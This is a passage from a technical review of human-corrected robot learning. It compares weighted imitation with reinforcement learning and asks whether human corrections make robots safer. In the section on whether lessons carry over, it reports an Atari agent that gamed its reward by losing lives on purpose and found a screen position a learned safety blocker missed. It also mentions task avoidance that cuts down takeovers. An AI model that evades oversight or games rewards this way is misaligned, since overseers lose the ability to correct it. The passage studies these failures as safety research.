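| HG-DAgger | 64% | 26% | 12% |
| HACO | 0% | 6% | 4% |
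| PVP, adapted | 100% | 32% | 34% |
| HIL-SERL | 98% | 36% | 16% |
| SiLRI | 100% | 46% | 66% |
| OHP-RL | 100% | 70% | 68% |

When the researchers removed the reinforcement learning loss from OHP-RL, success on the bell task fell to 34%. Together with HACO's results, this suggests that preferences from takeovers were not enough to define these tasks. The results probably differ from PVP4Real's because someone supervising a robot in a corridor can object to almost any bad behaviour as it happens, while a robot arm, like the lander, can move harmlessly for a long time without making progress.

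OHP-RL's advantage over SiLRI is clearest with rough corrections. In the sandbag task, the researchers had operators move the arm to a safe area instead of towards the goal. SiLRI's success rate fell from 66% to 30%, and OHP-RL's fell from 68% to 52%. A retreat is a poor action to copy, but it still indicates that the robot's proposed action was worse.

### Correcting the critic with a preference

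OHP-RL applies the preference to the actor. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also uses it to correct the critic. Without this correction, when a rescued attempt succeeds, the mistakes that made the rescue necessary also get credit. With the paper's discount factor of 0.98, an error 20 steps before the success can still get a value of 0.67.

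Their method, PACT, extends HIL-SERL as follows:

1. A small network learns from 20 demonstrations to estimate progress, on the assumption that progress rises evenly from 0 to 1 during each one.
2. After a successful attempt with takeovers, the computer looks for a drop in estimated progress of more than 0.045 within four steps. The suspect stretch begins there and ends when progress has begun to rise steadily again, or just before the takeover.
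3. At the takeover, the critic values both the person's action and the policy's. If the policy's action has the higher value, the difference is the correction.
4. The computer subtracts the correction from the critic's targets in the suspect stretch. The last step gets all of it and the first gets 5%.
5. The actor gets an extra loss that pulls its action towards the person's and pushes it away from the rejected one.

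If the critic assigns a value of 0.70 to the policy's action and 0.55 to the person's, the correction is 0.15. The target falls by 0.15 at the end of the suspect stretch, 0.03 in the middle and less than 0.01 at the beginning. If the critic already assigns the person's action a higher value, the target stays the same.

On five tasks with a real arm, PACT raised average success to 82.5%, from 58.0% with HIL-SERL. It also reduced the share of steps under human control from 47.1% to 32.3% and average training time from 81 to 63 minutes. The largest gain in success was in moving a part from one peg to another, from 10% to 62.5%. In an insertion task, success after 30 minutes was 90% with the full method, 80% without the extra actor loss and 60% without the repair to the critic.

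The evidence that the critic became more accurate is weaker. Liu, Liu and colleagues compared the critic's values on the suspect stretches with the returns that followed. Across all five tasks, HIL-SERL's values were too high by 0.02 to 0.11 and PACT's were too low by 0.04 to 0.15, with PACT's error the larger on four. But those returns came from attempts that a person had rescued. The policy alone would probably have earned less, so PACT's lower values may be more accurate, though this comparison can't settle it. The researchers describe their correction as a way to suppress overestimation, not as a precise value for each step. They also warn that the progress network can misplace the suspect stretch in tasks with repetitive motion or without steady progress.

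### Differences from RLHF on language models

In standard RLHF, people compare complete answers to the same prompt. A reward network learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then maximises its output while keeping the model close to a reference. The robot methods share some of these parts:

| Method | What people supply | Separate task reward | Main difference from RLHF on language models |
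| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TAMER | Ratings during the attempt | No | Picks the action with the best predicted rating and ignores later rewards |
| Christiano and colleagues | Comparisons of clips | No | Clips can start in different situations |
| RLIF | Moment of takeover | No | Fixed penalty, no reward network, no reference policy |
| RIFT | Emergency stop | No | Fixed penalty, no reward network |
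| HAPO | Takeovers and corrections | No | No reward network and no reinforcement learning |
| PVP4Real | Takeovers and corrections | No | Fixed values of +1 and −1 instead of a reward network |
| OHP-RL, PACT | Takeovers and corrections | Yes | Preferences only assist training on a success reward |

Only Christiano and colleagues' method is RLHF in the strict sense. TAMER learns its objective from ratings but leaves out the long-term planning of reinforcement learning. HAPO is closest to DPO and KTO, which language model developers use as alternatives to RLHF. Like RLHF, RIFT penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference policy, but it uses the intervention itself as the reward.

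Someone who compares two answers can read both, but a supervisor who takes over has seen only the start of the robot's behaviour. The takeover prevents the rest, so the supervisor's preference depends on an unchecked prediction of what the robot would have done, and some takeovers will have interrupted a robot that was about to succeed.

A reward network can also score new answers after the raters have finished, although its scores become less reliable the more those answers differ from the ones people compared. RLIF and RIFT have no such network, so a person must watch every training attempt. If no one is watching, the robot receives a reward of zero at every step, which is the highest reward either method can give.

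## Where weighted imitation and reinforcement learning differ

Weighted imitation and human-guided reinforcement learning can produce different policies from the same recordings. The methods differ mainly in where the weight or reward comes from, whether training can favour an action nobody recorded, whether training needs new attempts, and what happens when the person is wrong.

| Method | Source of the weight or reward | Can it favour an unrecorded action? | Does it need new attempts? | Effect of a clumsy correction |
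| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HG-DAgger | None, all corrections count equally | No | Yes, to collect corrections | The policy copies it |
| IWR, Sirius | Who was in control | No | Yes, to collect corrections | The policy copies it with extra weight |
| Hi-ORS | Success label | No | Yes, to collect successes | The policy copies it if the attempt succeeded |
| AWR, GR-BC | Estimated progress | No | No, though they help | It gets a low weight if the estimate is right |
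| RECAP | Estimated advantage, with corrections always positive | No | Yes, in rounds | The policy copies it as a good action |
| EIL, MILE, HAPO | Corrections and the timing of takeovers | Partly, by moving away from rejected actions | Yes, to collect takeovers | The policy copies it |
| HIL-SERL | Success classifier | Yes | Yes, throughout | The critic learns what it led to |
| RL Token, Res-HIL | Success label | Yes, near the base policy | Yes, throughout | An extra loss pulls the policy towards it |
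| RLIF | Takeovers | Yes | Yes, under supervision | Little, but a misjudged takeover changes the goal |
| OHP-RL, PACT | Success label and preferences | Yes | Yes, throughout | An extra loss pulls the policy towards it |

Training can use the same kind of signal in different ways. Sirius and RLIF both learn from human takeovers, but Sirius uses them to weight the actions it copies, while RLIF derives a reward from them. AWR and HIL-SERL both train for high return, but AWR copies recorded actions, while HIL-SERL trains its actor to choose actions to which a critic assigns high value.

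A method marked "no" in the third column can still produce actions that aren't in its data, because its network interpolates. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) describes the limit as the convex hull of the recorded actions, which is the set of all their weighted averages. If the recorded gripper movements range from 2 millimetres to the right to 4 millimetres to the left, AWR can produce a movement of 3 millimetres to the left but not 6. A policy that follows a critic can produce 6 if the critic's estimate keeps rising in that direction.

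This limit also protects against errors in the value function. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) uses AWR to avoid evaluating actions outside the data, where the value function's estimates are unreliable. An online method such as HIL-SERL can evaluate such actions because new attempts correct the estimates.

### One decision, worked through

Suppose a robot can grasp a sleeve in three ways. Grasp A leads to a folded shirt 70% of the time and makes up 60% of the recorded data. Grasp B succeeds 90% of the time and makes up 30% of the data. Grasp C succeeds 10% of the time and makes up the remaining 10%.

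Plain cloning reproduces these proportions, so it succeeds 0.6 × 70% + 0.3 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 70% of the time. With a reward of 1 for success, the value of the situation is 0.7, and the advantages are 0 for A, +0.2 for B and −0.6 for C.

AWR at a temperature of 0.2 gives A a weight of 1, B a weight of 2.72 and C a weight of 0.05. The new policy chooses A 42% of the time, B 57% and C less than 1%, and succeeds about 81% of the time. Conditioning on a positive advantage, as RECAP does, leaves only B and gives a success rate of 90%. If the threshold were slightly below zero, A would also count as positive, and the success rate would be 77%. AWR also gets close to 90% at a lower temperature, so the gap between 81% and 90% comes from how selective each method is at these settings.

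Weights based on takeovers can't distinguish A from B if the supervisor interrupts neither. If the supervisor interrupts every C, Sirius drops those actions. The corrections begin after the bad grasp, so they add no data about this choice. A and B therefore keep their ratio of two to one, and success rises to 77%. RLIF would also learn to avoid C, but its reward would not favor B over A.

Suppose a fourth grasp, D, would succeed 95% of the time but is not in the data. None of the weighted methods can select it. A robot that explores may try D, and the critic then learns that it is better than B. A person could also introduce D through a demonstration or a correction, after which AWR could give it a high weight.

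All of this assumes correct labels. The last column of the next table shows what happens if the raters always mistake the result of C for a good fold and mark it as a success.

| Training | True success, correct labels | True success, C always marked as a success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain cloning | 70% | 70% |
| Keeping only successful attempts | 77% | 69% |
| AWR, temperature 0.2 | 81% | 64% |
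| AWR, temperature 0.05 | 89% | 33% |
| Conditioning on positive advantage | 90% | 70% |
| Actor that maximises the critic's estimate | 90% | 10% |

A wrong label can do more harm when a method optimises harder. More practice doesn't help the actor in this case, because each new attempt with C is also wrongly labelled a success. The critic can limit the harm from clumsy corrections, but it can't fix a wrong definition of success.

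The figures for AWR and for conditioning also assume that the success rate of each grasp is known, but a single attempt shows only whether the grasp succeeded that time. If the advantage is computed from the outcome of one attempt, as in the original AWR, both methods reach about 77%, the same as keeping only the successes, because a lucky success with grasp A is rated as highly as a success with grasp B.

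A value function reduces the effect of luck by averaging over many attempts, but doesn't eliminate it. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* estimates an action's advantage as the value of the next situation minus the value of the current one. The paper notes that this estimate is biased when outcomes are partly random, because the action gets credit for whatever followed. RECAP's estimate over the next second has a similar weakness. If a sleeve happens to fall flat after a poor grasp, that grasp can get a positive label.

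### Whether RECAP is reinforcement learning

Amin and colleagues describe RECAP as repeated offline reinforcement learning, which learns from data that is already recorded. But RECAP trains its policy by supervised learning to predict the recorded actions. *ExToken* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for VLAs, calls RECAP an offline reinforcement learning framework and its policy training step "advantage-conditioned supervised learning".

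RECAP can be called reinforcement learning because of its objective. It has a reward and a value function, and the policy it tries to learn provably does at least as well as the reference policy if the estimates are right. It also learns from the robot's own failures and repeats the process with the improved policy. RECAP became faster at folding T-shirts and shorts without using corrections, whereas plain cloning of the same attempts would not have favored the fast ones.

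The case against calling RECAP reinforcement learning is that its update never changes an action because a critic predicts that a different one would be better. The network learns to predict the action that a person or policy took, given a label. With unlimited data and the usual setting, this is equivalent to cloning the action chunks with positive labels. RECAP's value function also reflects the performance of whoever produced the data, whereas HIL-SERL's critic can account for improvements the actor has made since the data was collected.

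The way RECAP explores also weakens the case for calling it reinforcement learning. It relies on the policy's randomness and on human interventions to find new solutions, an approach Amin and colleagues call relatively naive.

AWR and RECAP start from the same goal of improving on a reference policy, and both train on recorded actions. Both are therefore reinforcement learning if classified by their objective and imitation if classified by their update. Either criterion puts them in the same category, although Amin and colleagues' description of AWR as a kind of filtered imitation suggests that they belong in different ones.

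RECAP can therefore reasonably be called reinforcement learning, but it can't do everything that HIL-SERL or RL Token can. In the worked decision, RECAP finds B reliably but finds D only if D first occurs by chance or a person provides it. Sirius uses the same weighted loss as AWR but has neither a reward nor a value function, so it is imitation under either test.

### RECAP against AWR and PPO

Amin and colleagues compared RECAP with AWR and with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) on folding T-shirts and shorts. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely, while limiting how much each probability can change in one update. It normally learns from new attempts by the current policy.

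RECAP, AWR and PPO all trained on the data used for the final RECAP policy. According to the researchers, this slightly favoured AWR and PPO, because RECAP's improved policies had collected part of that data. RECAP still had by far the highest throughput. AWR reached a reasonable success rate but folded much more slowly. Neither AWR nor PPO improved much on the policy trained on demonstrations after RECAP's pretraining.

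All three methods used the same recorded data, but AWR and PPO started from the ordinary pretrained model, while RECAP started from one that had already learned to use advantage labels. Some of the gap could come from that pretraining.

PPO also ran under unfavourable conditions. It needs action probabilities, which the researchers approximated from the training error of a single denoising step. They also couldn't collect new robot data every few updates. To keep training stable, they set PPO's limit to 0.01. At that setting, the objective gains nothing from changing an action's estimated probability by more than about 1%, so the policy can hardly move away from its reference.

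*RL-100* shows that a similar objective can work well on robots under other conditions. Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) trained small diffusion policies. They could calculate the probability of each denoising step, so they applied PPO's limit to every step and assigned each one the advantage of the finished action. During offline training, they accepted an update only if a learned model of the task predicted an improvement of at least 5%. Between rounds, they collected new attempts and retrained the policy by imitation on the larger dataset.

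Averaged over eight real tasks, success was 67.8% after imitation, 91.8% after the offline rounds and 100% after a final stage of online practice. Success at folding a box rose from 48% to 96% in the offline rounds alone. On average, each task took about 115 demonstrations, 566 attempts in the offline rounds and 434 online. The policy after the offline rounds had more data as well as a different objective, so the gain from 67.8% to 91.8% reflects both. Still, these results make it hard to attribute PPO's poor performance against RECAP to its objective alone.

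#### Removing the robot's own attempts

On the same laundry task, Amin and colleagues trained a RECAP policy on only demonstrations and corrections, leaving out the robot's autonomous attempts. It did worse than the policy trained on all the data. They add that how useful corrections are relative to autonomous attempts varies between tasks, and that using both generally worked best.

This result supports keeping the robot's own data, but it is unclear what data the reduced policy was trained on. The appendix to the 2025 version of the paper lists autonomous attempts as the only new data for T-shirts and shorts. If that also holds for this test, the reduced policy was trained only on demonstrations, and the result does not measure the value of corrections.

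### Sirius against implicit Q-learning

Liu and colleagues compared Sirius with implicit Q-learning (IQL), an offline reinforcement learning algorithm. IQL estimates how good a situation is if the robot chooses well among the actions in the data, without evaluating actions outside the data. It does this by penalising underestimates more than overestimates. In the worked decision, the ordinary value is 0.70. If IQL weights underestimates nine times as heavily as overestimates, its value is 0.84, closer to the 0.90 of the best grasp.

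The policy then learns by weighted cloning, with weights based on the estimated advantage. The comparison is therefore between weights from human takeovers and weights from learned values, rather than between imitation and a policy that follows a critic.

The researchers trained IQL on the data that Sirius had collected, using the same policy network. The reward was 1 for success, 0.25 for every step under human control, −0.25 for every step shortly before a takeover and 0 otherwise, which worked better than rewarding success alone. Sirius clearly outperformed IQL on all four tasks.

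Liu and colleagues attribute IQL's failure to the data. A person rescued every attempt that was going wrong, so every recorded attempt ended in success. A value function trained on such data can learn which situations are further from the end, but the data contain no examples of what happens when nobody helps. Sirius doesn't need recorded failures, because the takeovers show where the robot was doing badly.

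The reward may also have hurt IQL's performance. If a person takes over for 20 steps, the reward subtracts 3.75 points over the 15 steps before the takeover and adds 5 for the correction. Before discounting, the attempt scores 1.25 points more than one that succeeds without help, so the reward can favor attempts that need a person's help. The result is good evidence that takeover weights suit data from a closely supervised robot, but weaker evidence about offline reinforcement learning in general.

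### HIL-SERL against HG-DAgger

Luo, Xu and colleagues designed their comparison to give both methods the same amount of human help. HG-DAgger started from a policy cloned from as many demonstrations as HIL-SERL received. It then ran for the same number of attempts, with a comparable number of interventions in each. They tested every policy in 100 trials per task.

HIL-SERL succeeded in all of them, while the paper's average for imitation was 49.7%. That average includes the Jenga and flipping tasks, where the researchers used plain cloning on 50 and 200 demonstrations because corrections were impractical. HG-DAgger averaged 54.2% on the ten tasks where it was used, but its success rate varied widely, with 95% at clipping a cable in place, 79% at installing a solid-state drive, 29% at inserting a memory card and 2% at fitting the timing belt.

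Human intervention fell consistently during training with HIL-SERL, but not with HG-DAgger. Luo, Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to inconsistent human corrections and to HIL-SERL's ability to learn from the robot's own successes and failures. They also plotted the gripper's paths during training on the memory card task. HIL-SERL's paths narrowed into a funnel leading to the slot, while HG-DAgger's stayed more spread out.

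HIL-SERL's large advantage over HG-DAgger does not necessarily extend to weighted imitation. HG-DAgger discards the robot's own actions, and in experiments by Mandlekar and colleagues, IWR, a weighted imitation method, beat it by 12 to 18 percentage points. HIL-SERL also had information that HG-DAgger lacked, from a success classifier trained on about 1,200 labelled images.

The researchers also tested reinforcement learning methods that rely more heavily on demonstrations on three tasks, giving each method 200 demonstrations to start. DAPG keeps the actor close to the demonstrated actions, residual RL adds a learned adjustment to a cloned policy, and IBRL combines a cloned policy with one trained with reinforcement learning.

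| Success rate | Memory card | Dashboard | Flipping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HG-DAgger (plain cloning for flipping) | 29% | 41% | 46% |
| DAPG | 8% | 18% | 72% |
| Residual RL | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| IBRL | 75% | 0% | 95% |
| HIL-SERL | 100% | 100% | 100% |

All three did well at flipping and badly at the dashboard, so reinforcement learning alone was not enough. Luo, Xu and colleagues argue that a method tied to a cloned policy inherits that policy's weaknesses on precise tasks. This can't be the whole explanation, because Res-HIL also adds an adjustment to a weak cloned policy and reached 96% on the hard peg task. Human takeovers during Res-HIL's training may have made the difference.

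### A larger comparison in simulation

Park and colleagues tested separately how a method estimates values and how it turns them into a policy. They trained value functions in several ways, then derived policies from the same values by AWR and by a method called DDPG+BC. The latter maximises

Q(s, μ(s)) + α log π(a | s)

where μ(s) is the policy's average action, a is the recorded action and α sets the strength of the cloning term. RL Token and Res-HIL have objectives of the same general form, with a critic's estimate and a pull towards a reference action. The study covered eight simulated environments and 15,488 training runs, and the researchers tuned the strength of each method separately in every setting.

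DDPG+BC matched or beat AWR in 15 of 16 combinations of environment and value-learning method. The scales in the table differ between tasks, but higher is always better.

| Task and value learning | AWR | DDPG+BC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Walking figure, exploratory data, IQL | 99 | 191 |
| Ant-like robot in a maze, contrastive learning | 37 | 58 |
| Kitchen tasks, IQL | 80 | 86 |
| Manipulation from images, contrastive learning | 13 | 16 |
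| Manipulation from images, IQL | 23 | 20 |

Besides the limit to the convex hull, the researchers give two reasons for AWR's weakness. First, a few actions with very high weights can dominate training, which leads to overfitting. An action with a weight of e¹⁰ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with a weight of e². Second, every weight is positive, so a large network with little data can memorise all the recorded actions, including the bad ones, and end up close to plain cloning.

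Their conclusion that developers should always prefer a method like DDPG+BC to weighted cloning is too strong for supervised robots. The largest gains came on data collected by exploratory policies, which contains many poor actions. The gains on the kitchen tasks were small, and the one exception was manipulation from images, the setting closest to the robots described here.

Later evidence supports only part of the advice. The laundry comparison by Amin and colleagues also found that AWR made poor use of a value function, but PPO, the policy-gradient method it tested, did no better. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* still chose AWR in 2026, because it imposes the restriction that Park and colleagues criticise.

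Another of their findings applies to both families. When they let offline policies keep practising, in many environments the policies became more accurate in the situations they reached themselves, while accuracy on the original data stayed flat. Data from noisier experts, which covered more situations, also generally produced better policies than data from near-perfect ones. Both results fit the case for human corrections, because takeovers add data from the situations a particular policy reaches.

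### Why the results seem to disagree

Weighted imitation outperformed reinforcement learning in the Sirius experiments, but reinforcement learning did better in the HIL-SERL ones. Differences in the data explain much of this contrast. In Sirius, the reinforcement learning method, IQL, trained on a fixed set of attempts that people had rescued, all of them successful. HIL-SERL's robot could fail, try again and collect data its critic lacked. RECAP and RL-100 also recorded failed attempts. A developer who can't let the robot fail therefore has less reason to expect a learned value function to help.

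The choice of method also depends on the network's size and type. HIL-SERL trained its small policies on a single consumer graphics card while the robot practised. One round of RECAP averaged about 200 hours of computing on an H100, a data-centre processor, and took as many as 520. Updating a policy as large as RECAP's after every attempt would be impractical, and flow matching makes gradient methods harder to apply. Advantage labels avoid both problems, so they can be the better choice for a large VLA even if following a critic works better for a small network.

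The studies also measured different things. The comparison of RECAP with AWR and PPO mostly measured speed, because success on T-shirts and shorts was already close to its maximum. RECAP's strict threshold for this task selects strongly for fast motion, whereas AWR at a moderate temperature still copies much of the ordinary, slower motion. The Sirius study measured success rate and human workload, and the methods it compared might have ranked differently on speed.

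Finally, the Sirius, RECAP and HIL-SERL papers each report that their own method beat competing methods, which each team ran itself. A team can get this result without bad faith, because it knows best how to tune its own system. HIL-SERL, for instance, did far worse in the ReF-HIL experiments than in its own paper. Park and colleagues had less at stake in comparing AWR with DDPG+BC, since both methods already existed, but their study was in simulation and used no human corrections.

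## Whether corrections make robots safer

Researchers often present human corrections as a safety measure. In their survey of VLA safety, Li, Yin and colleagues list HAPO and Hi-ORS among the defences a developer can apply during training. But the experiments with both methods measured how often the robot completed its task. Better task performance may well prevent some accidents, though how many depends on what "unsafe" means and on what the operators were correcting.

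### Four meanings of "unsafe"

An unsafe robot may fail at its task, damage something it touches, exceed a set limit, or do something that is harmful only in certain situations.

| Meaning | Example | Usual measure | Main correction studies that report it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task failure | The robot leaves a shirt crumpled | Success rate | Nearly all |
| Damaging contact | The arm knocks over a glass | Collisions, dropped objects | The driving studies, and Res-HIL in part |
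| Breach of a stated limit | The arm leaves its permitted workspace | Share of attempts with a violation | The driving studies, which counted road departures |
| Harm that depends on context | The robot pours hot water while a hand is over the mug | Share of hazardous instructions completed or refused | None |

Task success does not measure safety, because a robot can run out of time on a shirt without hurting anything, or knock over a glass and still finish the shirt. Speed and workspace limits also miss some hazards, since a robot can stay within both while pouring hot water onto someone's hand instead of into a mug.

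The measures also don't reflect how serious a collision is. Li, Yin and colleagues define the violation rate as the share of attempts with at least one unsafe action, and the collision rate as the number of collisions per step, averaged over attempts. Suppose two robots each make 100 attempts of 1,000 steps. One brushes the table ten times in each of 10 attempts, and the other hits a person once in each of 10 attempts. Both have a violation rate of 10%, but the collision rate of the robot that hits people is a tenth of the other's.

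Most correction studies report success, speed or the share of time under human control. *BEE* (2026), a method that estimates how consistently people correct each part of a VLA's proposed action, is typical. It reports an average success rate of 91.2%, against 57.5% for the better of two competing methods, and the lowest rate of human intervention on every real task.

These numbers can leave out a lot of unsafe behaviour. In tests of four manipulation policies, *SafeStage* (2026) found that about a third of attempts succeeded, but 70.84% of the successes violated the task's safety requirement. Adding a general safety reminder to the instruction lowered this only to 69.98%. The benchmark contains hazards by design, so the share of unsafe successes should be lower in everyday jobs.

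### The argument from corrections to safety

The case that corrections make robots safer rests on five claims:

1. The operator notices the hazard.
2. The operator acts before it does harm.
3. The correction teaches the robot about the hazard, and not only about the task.
4. The robot applies the lesson in new situations.
5. When takeovers become rarer, the danger has fallen too.

A weakness in any of these claims limits the benefit. If each of the first four held for 80% of hazards, independently of the others, the robot would learn to handle only 41% of hazards.

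#### Noticing the hazard and acting in time

*UniIntervene++* (2026) notes that HG-DAgger, RLIF and HIL-SERL generally rely on the operator to monitor the robot. If the operator overlooks a hazard, the data will contain no correction for it. An operator who watches only colour video also can't see some hazards, such as a hot pan. Li, Yin and colleagues describe Safe-Night VLA, a system that adds thermal and depth cameras because colour images don't show physical states such as heat.

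Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested human blocking under conditions that favoured the person. Reinforcement learning agents learned three Atari games in which the researchers had declared certain outcomes catastrophic:

- in Pong, moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen
- in Space Invaders, shooting the player's own defensive barriers
- in Road Runner, losing a life on the first level

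A person watched every frame of a slowed-down game for about 4.5 hours. Whenever the agent chose a catastrophic action, the person substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty. A network called the Blocker then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, a factor of 50.

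The experiment suggests that an attentive person can prevent simple hazards, given enough time. Saunders and colleagues chose only catastrophes that the agent could still avoid at the last moment, and they could slow the game down. Neither condition is guaranteed with a real robot. A gripper moving at 25 centimetres per second travels half a metre during the average delay of 2 seconds in the Sirius experiments. Some accidents also become unavoidable long before they happen, for example when a robot picks up a full tray off balance.

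#### Whether the correction covers the hazard

A correction records what the operator did but not why. An operator who lifts the gripper over a glass may be protecting the glass or getting a better angle on the sleeve behind it. The policy receives the same actions in both cases.

Serious hazards are also rare, so few corrections concern them. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a person needs to spend watching as

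time = (time per observation) × (observations per catastrophe) × (catastrophes needed)

In Pong, collecting 120 examples of attempted catastrophes took about 4.4 hours, at 0.8 seconds per observation and one attempt every 166 observations. The untrained agent attempted catastrophes often, but once it had learned to avoid them, it attempted one in about 100,000 observations. At that rate, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days. A robot that starts from a competent pretrained policy is more like the trained agent, so its operators may see very few examples of the worst hazards.

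*When Human Corrections Travel* (Subbaraju, Zaland and Bhuyan, 2026) warns that an update can raise average success while suppressing a rare safety intervention. It is a position paper without experiments, but the arithmetic of weighted imitation makes the risk plausible. For example, 5 of 1,000 equally long corrections might keep the arm away from a hot pan. If corrections make up half of the training weight, as in Sirius, those five account for 0.25% of it, so a policy that ignored them would have almost the same loss.

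When hazards depend on context, practice at a task can make a robot less safe. *HazardArena* (2026) describes tests of π0 on a real arm with pairs of instructions, one safe and one hazardous, that required similar movements. After fine-tuning on safe tasks alone, the robot completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the hazardous ones. The skill transferred to the hazardous instructions because nothing in the training data distinguished them from the safe ones. When the researchers added examples of refusal, hazardous completions fell to 0.4% and success on the safe tasks stayed about the same, at 47.4%.

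The same could happen with corrections. If people correct a robot only while it does acceptable jobs, it gets better at the movements and learns nothing about when to refuse. HazardArena's results also suggest a remedy, which is to collect corrections for hazardous instructions on purpose. (A low rate of hazardous completions can overstate the benefit, because a robot that starts a dangerous task and drops the object hasn't refused it.)

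#### Whether the lesson carries over

In Pong, the Blocker stopped every catastrophe when transferred to agents with other designs, and even to an agent that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

Road Runner was harder because the agent could score more points by losing a life at the right moment and repeating part of the first level than by playing the second. An early version of the Blocker prevented this for 16 million frames. The agent then learned to move along the very top of the screen to the right corner and wait there for its pursuer. The Blocker apparently did not classify this unfamiliar position as dangerous, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 training labels and retrained the network, which reduced the average death rate by a factor of 20.

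Reinforcement learning searches for whatever earns reward, so it can find gaps in a learned safety rule that ordinary testing misses. Weighted imitation searches much less, but it can still produce unsafe actions in situations its data doesn't cover.

Behavior learned from corrections may also fail to transfer between robots. A quick retreat that is safe for a small arm could swing a longer one into a shelf. Subbaraju and colleagues therefore propose that developers who share corrections across robots test each update on every receiving robot before deployment. They also want the shared data to keep each correction's context, including how urgent it was.

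#### Whether fewer takeovers mean less danger

Supervisors take over less often when a robot becomes safer, but also when they pay less attention or the robot avoids its task. The simulated lander that never landed is an extreme example of avoiding the task.

A robot can also forget. Saunders and colleagues measured how often the trained Pong agent still tried to enter the forbidden zone, although the Blocker stopped it each time:

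| Agent after training | Attempted catastrophes per episode |
| --- | --- |
| Still learning, with random variation in its actions | 0.012 |
| Still learning, always taking its most likely action | 0.079 |
| Learning switched off, with random variation | 0.003 |
| Learning switched off, always taking its most likely action | 0 |

The rate fell only when learning stopped. During continued training, the probability the agent gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 30%. The agent now rarely encountered the danger, so later updates could erase what it had learned about avoiding it. In a comparison, an agent that received large penalties but was not blocked never stopped causing catastrophes entirely. Sirius and HIL-SERL keep old corrections in the training data, which should reduce forgetting, but their experiments did not measure forgetting for rare hazards.

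Another problem is that a better robot attempts more tasks per hour. Suppose a robot attempts to fold 10 shirts an hour and fails at 20% of them, which is two failures an hour. If training halves the failure rate and doubles the number of successes per hour, roughly what RECAP achieved on its harder tasks, the robot makes about 18 attempts an hour and still fails about 1.8 times. If a fixed share of failures damages something, the risk of damage per shirt halves, but the risk per hour barely falls.

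*MANIGUARD* (2026), a benchmark for manipulation safety, measured this effect. Fine-tuning on data with safety annotations raised safe task completion from near zero to between 7.5% and 29.8%, depending on the policy. But it also roughly doubled how often the policies engaged with the task, so the share of all attempts with a violation could rise. For example, if a policy engages in 40% of attempts and breaks a rule in half of those, it breaks a rule in 20% of all attempts. If it later engages in 80% and breaks a rule in 30% of those, the total rises to 24%. Between 6% and 21% of the fine-tuned policies' successes still included a violation.

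### Training on an explicit safety signal

A developer can measure unsafe behaviour directly and train the policy to reduce it. Studies that do this give better evidence about safety than success rates do, but little of that evidence involves human corrections.

#### SafeVLA's cost budget

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, trained a simulated household robot with a reward for doing its task and a separate cost for unsafe behaviour. The policy has to solve

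maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ b

where J_r is the expected total reward, J_c the expected total cost and b a budget that the developer sets. Training turns the limit into an adjustable price λ:

maximise J_r(π) − λ ( J_c(π) − b )

The penalty weight rises while the average cost is over the budget and falls while it is under. Suppose a shortcut past a shelf of glasses earns 1 extra point of reward and adds 5 points of cost on average. At a weight of 0.1, the shortcut still gains 0.5 points overall. At 0.3, it loses 0.5 points, and the policy learns to avoid it. In the experiments, adjusting the weight this way gave a higher success rate than any fixed weight that kept within the same budget.

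Rules in the simulator assign a cost of 1 to each unsafe event. These events are collisions in tight corners, collisions with obstacles that have gone out of view, damage to fragile objects near the target, knocking down precariously placed objects, and contact with dangerous equipment. The table gives success rates, with the average cost per attempt in brackets.

| Training | Finding an object | Picking it up | Fetching it |
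| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation (SPOC-DINOv2) | 43% (13.5) | 86% (10.3) | 14% (14.0) |
| Reinforcement learning on task reward (FLaRe) | 82% (12.4) | 91% (7.1) | 61% (43.4) |
| The same with costs as a fixed penalty | 75% (4.8) | 92% (7.5) | 45% (18.2) |
| SafeVLA | 87% (1.9) | 93% (0.4) | 64% (8.1) |

On the fetching task, FLaRe succeeded more than four times as often as the imitation policy, but its safety cost was three times as high. On the other two tasks, it succeeded more often and had a lower safety cost. Training for success alone can therefore make a robot more or less safe.

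SafeVLA reduced the total cost over the three tasks by 83.58% compared with FLaRe, with slightly higher success. Its robot still averaged about 8 points of cost per fetching attempt, and a bumped corner adds as much to the score as a falling knife. The budget applies to the average, so an individual attempt can exceed it. When Zhang and colleagues changed the lighting, colours and materials, the average cost of finding an object rose from 1.9 to 2.9, still far below FLaRe's cost in normal conditions.

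The researchers also gave the robots tasks they could hardly ever complete, so success rates would not have distinguished FLaRe from SafeVLA. FLaRe's average cost rose to 71.7 because its robot kept colliding with things, while SafeVLA's was 2.2.

The training scenes mattered as much as the algorithm. When Zhang and colleagues trained on simple one-room scenes without the built-in hazards, the safety cost on the object-finding task was 5.0 instead of 1.9. The policy had to encounter dangerous situations to learn to avoid them. Such encounters are easy to arrange in simulation but not on a supervised real robot, where the operator's job is to prevent them. SafeVLA's training used no human feedback, so its results don't show that human corrections would have the same effect.

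#### Stopping a task that has already started

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, examined what happens when a robot has to abandon a task halfway. They first tested methods that train a vision-language-action (VLA) model not to perform a prohibited task. In simulation, the original policy started the task, and the retrained policy then took over. Some retrained policies never switched on a stove from the normal starting position but switched it on in every attempt when they took over midway. Others left the task unfinished but dropped the bottle the robot was holding.

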